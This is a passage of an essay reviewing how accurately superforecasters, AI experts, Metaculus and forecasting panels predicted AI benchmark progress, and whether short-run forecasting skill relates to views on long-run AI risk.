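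Steinhardt's full ranking put Metaculus and himself first, then the AI experts from a tournament held in 2022, then that tournament's superforecasters, and Hypermind last. The middle of this ranking is uncertain because the tournament had no question about 2023, so he compared its forecasts for 2024 with those Metaculus made a year later, rather than with actual results. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 15% chance that it would exceed the experts'. Each group had put its own chance at 5%.

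*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from Steinhardt's results that machine learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year. His evidence doesn't support this, because nobody recorded the researchers' forecasts in the first year, and his low opinion of them came from hallway conversations. He suspects that experts forecast better when they have to write down a number and have a little money at stake, and that those who volunteer a forecast are more likely to be right.

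### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with deadlines from 2024 to 2100. It paid them for accuracy and for arguments that persuaded others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views.

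By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses them, and its summary gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI outcomes. (For the three benchmarks, these are presumably the chances of a score at least as high as the one AI reached.)

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
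|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Each of the four results was two to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If the outcomes were independent, these ratios could be multiplied (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7), making the full set of results about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts. But all four outcomes depended mostly on how fast language models learned to reason, so together they are probably not much stronger evidence that the experts understood AI better than any one of them is alone.

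Some of the superforecasters' errors came from being unfamiliar with recent results. Steinhardt notes that their first forecasts for MATH had a 95th percentile of 55%, although Minerva had just scored 50.3%, and that they raised these forecasts later in the tournament. One participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress.

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

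Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and could easily be due to chance. The overall scores were similar partly because errors on different topics cancelled out. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to which group's AI forecasts to trust.

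The institute also gave the questions to educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. So the questions could separate good forecasters from poor ones. But the individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The institute points out that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly, and the simple rules do well on both.

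### The median and the individuals

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move a typical participant from the 50th percentile to around the 84th. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports weak evidence that the median was more accurate than a forecast of no change, and no evidence that it was more accurate than a forecast that the existing trend would continue.

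A median helps when people err in different directions. Suppose five people forecast 10, 30, 40, 60 and 90, and the outcome is 50. Their average error is 24, but the median forecast of 40 misses by only 10. If they instead forecast 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, the median misses by 30, the same as the average error, because everyone was too low.

Forecasters of AI benchmarks have often erred in the same direction. Steinhardt's crowd underestimated progress on MATH, and so did both groups in the tournament. Adding more people who read the same news and shared the same expectations would not have helped much. Taking the median also discards the few high forecasts that turn out to be right.

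### Metaculus and the "near chance" criticism

Metaculus has a longer record on AI than most panels, and people disagree about how good that record is. Critics put the Brier score of its crowd forecast on yes-or-no questions about AI at 0.237 and called this near chance, since answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

In reply, Metaculus reviewed all its resolved AI questions, 64 yes-or-no and 88 numerical. It found that the critics' figure came from a small subset and that the score on all 64 yes-or-no questions was 0.207. It also published results for a second forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to people with good records and then moves the combined probability further from 50%.

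| Forecast | Brier score, yes-or-no questions | CRPS, numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd forecast | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Knowing nothing (50%, or an even spread) | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The second part of the reply is that 0.207 is a better score than it looks. A forecaster who states the correct probability p still expects a penalty of p(1 − p), which is higher than 0.207 when p is between about 29% and 71%. When Metaculus simulated its 64 questions assuming the crowd's average forecasts were exactly right, nearly a quarter of the simulated scores were worse than 0.207, so a perfectly calibrated crowd could have had this record.

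The reply is right that luck is a poor explanation. A forecaster who knows nothing but gives probabilities other than 50% will on average score worse than 0.25. For example, one who says 30% or 70% at random about coin flips has an expected score of 0.29. Over 64 independent questions the standard error would be 0.025, so a score of 0.207 would be more than three standard errors better than expected.

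Still, always answering 50% is easier to beat than always answering the base rate. If 30% of the events happened, always answering 30% would have scored almost the same as the crowd, and forecasters know that most proposed events don't happen by their deadline. The crowd's score of 0.207 is also an average over the whole time each question was open, so it includes forecasts made shortly before the answer was known, when the news had made it easier to guess. For both reasons, the score is weaker evidence that the crowd can forecast well a year ahead.

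Metaculus also reports that its users did considerably better on numerical questions than on yes-or-no questions. Measured against a forecast made with no knowledge, the crowd's skill was 44% on numerical questions and 17% on yes-or-no questions. But for numerical questions, that no-knowledge forecast is spread evenly over the whole range the question writer allowed. Anyone who knows the current value of a quantity can rule out much of that range, so some of the 44% requires no foresight.

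Moving forecasts away from 50% improved scores on the yes-or-no questions but slightly worsened them on the numerical ones. A Metaculus researcher explained that on the worst numerical questions the crowd was already overconfident, and the adjustment made it more so. The unadjusted crowd's advantage is larger under the logarithmic score, which penalises such errors more heavily.

Metaculus had an interest in the result, as a reader of the review remarked, though it lets outsiders download its data. Any review also covers only the questions with answers so far. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, analysed 111 AI questions that it had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, and only 69 had a clear answer by June 2023. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve early only if it happens. A review before 2030 therefore counts the events that have already happened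 but leaves out those that haven't, which can make forecasters look too cautious.

Metaculus's AI questions also cover laws, company funding and the popularity of research fields, and the review warns that a good record across this mix doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular question. Later evidence from Steinhardt's second round is narrower but more relevant to AI's abilities, and the Metaculus crowd did best in that round.

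### The monthly panel since June 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, LEAP, is too new to have many graded forecasts. Most of its questions have deadlines in 2030 or 2040, and the answers for 2026 will be official only after the year ends. A few outcomes are already clear enough to compare with the forecasts.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public between 18 August and 15 September 2025. It asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

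The Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, was proved in November 2026, 14 years before the deadline. A mathematician guided the early work, but Claude surely helped substantially.

This was more surprising than the 2040 forecast suggests. The median expert gave a 60% chance by the end of 2040, which results in a modest Brier penalty of 0.16. But if the chance was the same in every month, that forecast implies only about a 7% chance by 20 November 2026. The same calculation gives 12% for an expert who said 81%, and 3% for one who said 30%. The real figures were probably lower, since most experts would have expected AI to be better at mathematics in the 2030s than in 2026. Events with a 7% chance do happen, so this one alone would not show that the panel was badly calibrated.

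Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's panelists forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

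The result is less dramatic when counted in problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of the 15 problems in the set. Four earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before. With 15 problems, the standard error on a score of 33% is about 12 points. The benchmark's problems also change regularly and the question takes the best score on any set, so a lucky result can raise the answer but an unlucky one can't lower it. The forecast of 14% was still too low, but AI's ability may have grown less than the jump in the score suggests.

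In its fifth survey, the institute asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, its own benchmark. By July 2026, several AI systems had probably matched them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human results date from July 2024 and come from people who worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts. The company has a commercial interest, but the objection is fair, because comparing AI systems with two-year-old human answers requires a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time.

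Live contests avoid this problem. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in Metaculus's summer tournament on 20 August. De Neufville works with a company that makes an AI forecasting system, though a year earlier he had written that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters. The standings were provisional, and luck strongly affects the results of a single tournament.

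Other forecasts for 2026 are still open. For example, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the leading AI companies' value per employee, which started at $14.2 million, would end the year between $13 million and $21 million. The Forecasting Research Institute has also begun to repeat questions. In its eighth survey, it asked again about AI's effect on society by 2040, a year after first asking, so it can now track how the same panel's views change as well as how accurate the panel was.

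The panel's early misses resemble those of other forecasters. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and AI experts less, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so the finding suits his view, but he says his own forecasts also underestimated progress.

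Jessica Taylor's collection seems to contradict Todd, because nearly all the public predictions about 2025 in it were too optimistic. The two mostly differ in how they treat lateness. Todd suggests readers would have done well to assume that whatever AI company heads expected in six months would take six to 18 months. By this standard, a prediction that comes true after a year instead of six months is roughly right, but Taylor would mark it false.

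### What short-run accuracy says about views of 2100

Nobody can grade most forecasts of catastrophe in time to use the result. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the panel's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. If someone else says 5% by 2030 and no catastrophe happens by then, that outcome will have been only 1.05 times as likely under the experts' forecast as under the other one (0.997/0.95), which is almost no evidence about which forecast was better. One purpose of the 2022 tournament was to find a substitute for this kind of grading, by checking whether people who are accurate about the next few years hold different views about the distant future.

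The institute divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of existential risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Similarly, entrants to the AI Digest survey who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

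This could be a real finding. Estimating a benchmark score two years ahead mostly takes knowledge of recent results and sensible use of trends. Estimating the risk by 2100 depends on other judgements, such as whether very capable AI would pursue aims that people did not intend, and whether governments would react in time. Someone who excels at the first task could be no better than anyone else at the second. The discussions in the tournament fit this explanation, since superforecasters could correct a forecast about MATH once they knew of Minerva but had no comparable fact to settle an argument about 2100.

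It could also be an effect of too few questions. If luck makes up much of an accuracy score, it hides any connection between skill and beliefs. The model used earlier for the AI Digest leaderboard gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. The observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the share of score differences that comes from skill. The table applies this to 38 questions, assuming a true correlation of 0.3 between forecasting skill and beliefs about risk.

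| Correlation between the questions' outcomes | Share due to skill | Correlation a researcher would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 16% | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 7% | 0.08 |

With 169 participants, a correlation has to be about 0.15 or more to be statistically significant. If the outcomes were even slightly related, the study would probably not have detected a true correlation of 0.3. The outcomes clearly were related in part, since the AI questions turned out the same way. In some respects the model gives luck too large a role, but the participants were also mostly good forecasters, and the effects of skill are hard to detect among people of similar skill.

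The mixture of subjects could also have hidden a connection between accuracy and worry about AI. Participants who expected all technology to advance quickly, and therefore worried more about AI, would have gained on the AI questions and lost on hydrogen and carbon capture, so their overall accuracy would look average. Accuracy on AI alone is a more relevant measure, and on it the comparison between groups points the other way from the overall result. The specialists gave higher probabilities to AI's actual progress and were also more pessimistic about its long-run risks. But this is a single comparison between two groups, and the AI results they were scored on amounted to nearly one surprise. The comparison is evidence that the specialists were right about the speed of AI, but it provides little evidence about whether they are right about its dangers.

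The near-zero correlation seems at least as likely to result from the small number of questions as from a real lack of relationship, and the data can't show which is right. It is therefore a reason not to dismiss anyone's view of 2100 because of their short-run record, but it isn't evidence that short-run skill is irrelevant.

More questions would help only if forecasters who disagree about the long run gave different answers to them. On many of the tournament's short-run questions, the experts and superforecasters gave similar answers although they disagreed strongly about the risks by 2100, so the outcomes can't be used as evidence for either group's view. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, and a search for indicators that predict what happens later. Finding such indicators is harder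 than running the tournaments, because someone has to show that people with different long-run views expect different values.

Outcomes can also be evidence about long-run views without any ranking of forecasters. The superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 when they assumed that human-level or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. By their own reasoning, evidence that such AI will come sooner should raise their estimate. Their misses on the benchmarks and the Olympiad are some evidence that it will.

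The same figures allow a check for contradictions. If R is the overall risk and P is the chance that such AI arrives by 2070, R must be at least P × 4R, so P can't be more than 25%. But the median superforecaster gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that artificial general intelligence exists, and a 74.8% chance by 2100, which gives about 42% for 2070 on a straight line between the two. This suggests that at least one of the estimates would have changed if the participants had compared them. It doesn't prove that any one person was inconsistent, because the definitions differ and the medians come from different sets of people.

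The next large group of the tournament's questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and AI experts put it at 9%. If he does affirm it, that would show that the superforecasters were far too confident, but it would be weak evidence about AI experts in general because only five of them answered the question.
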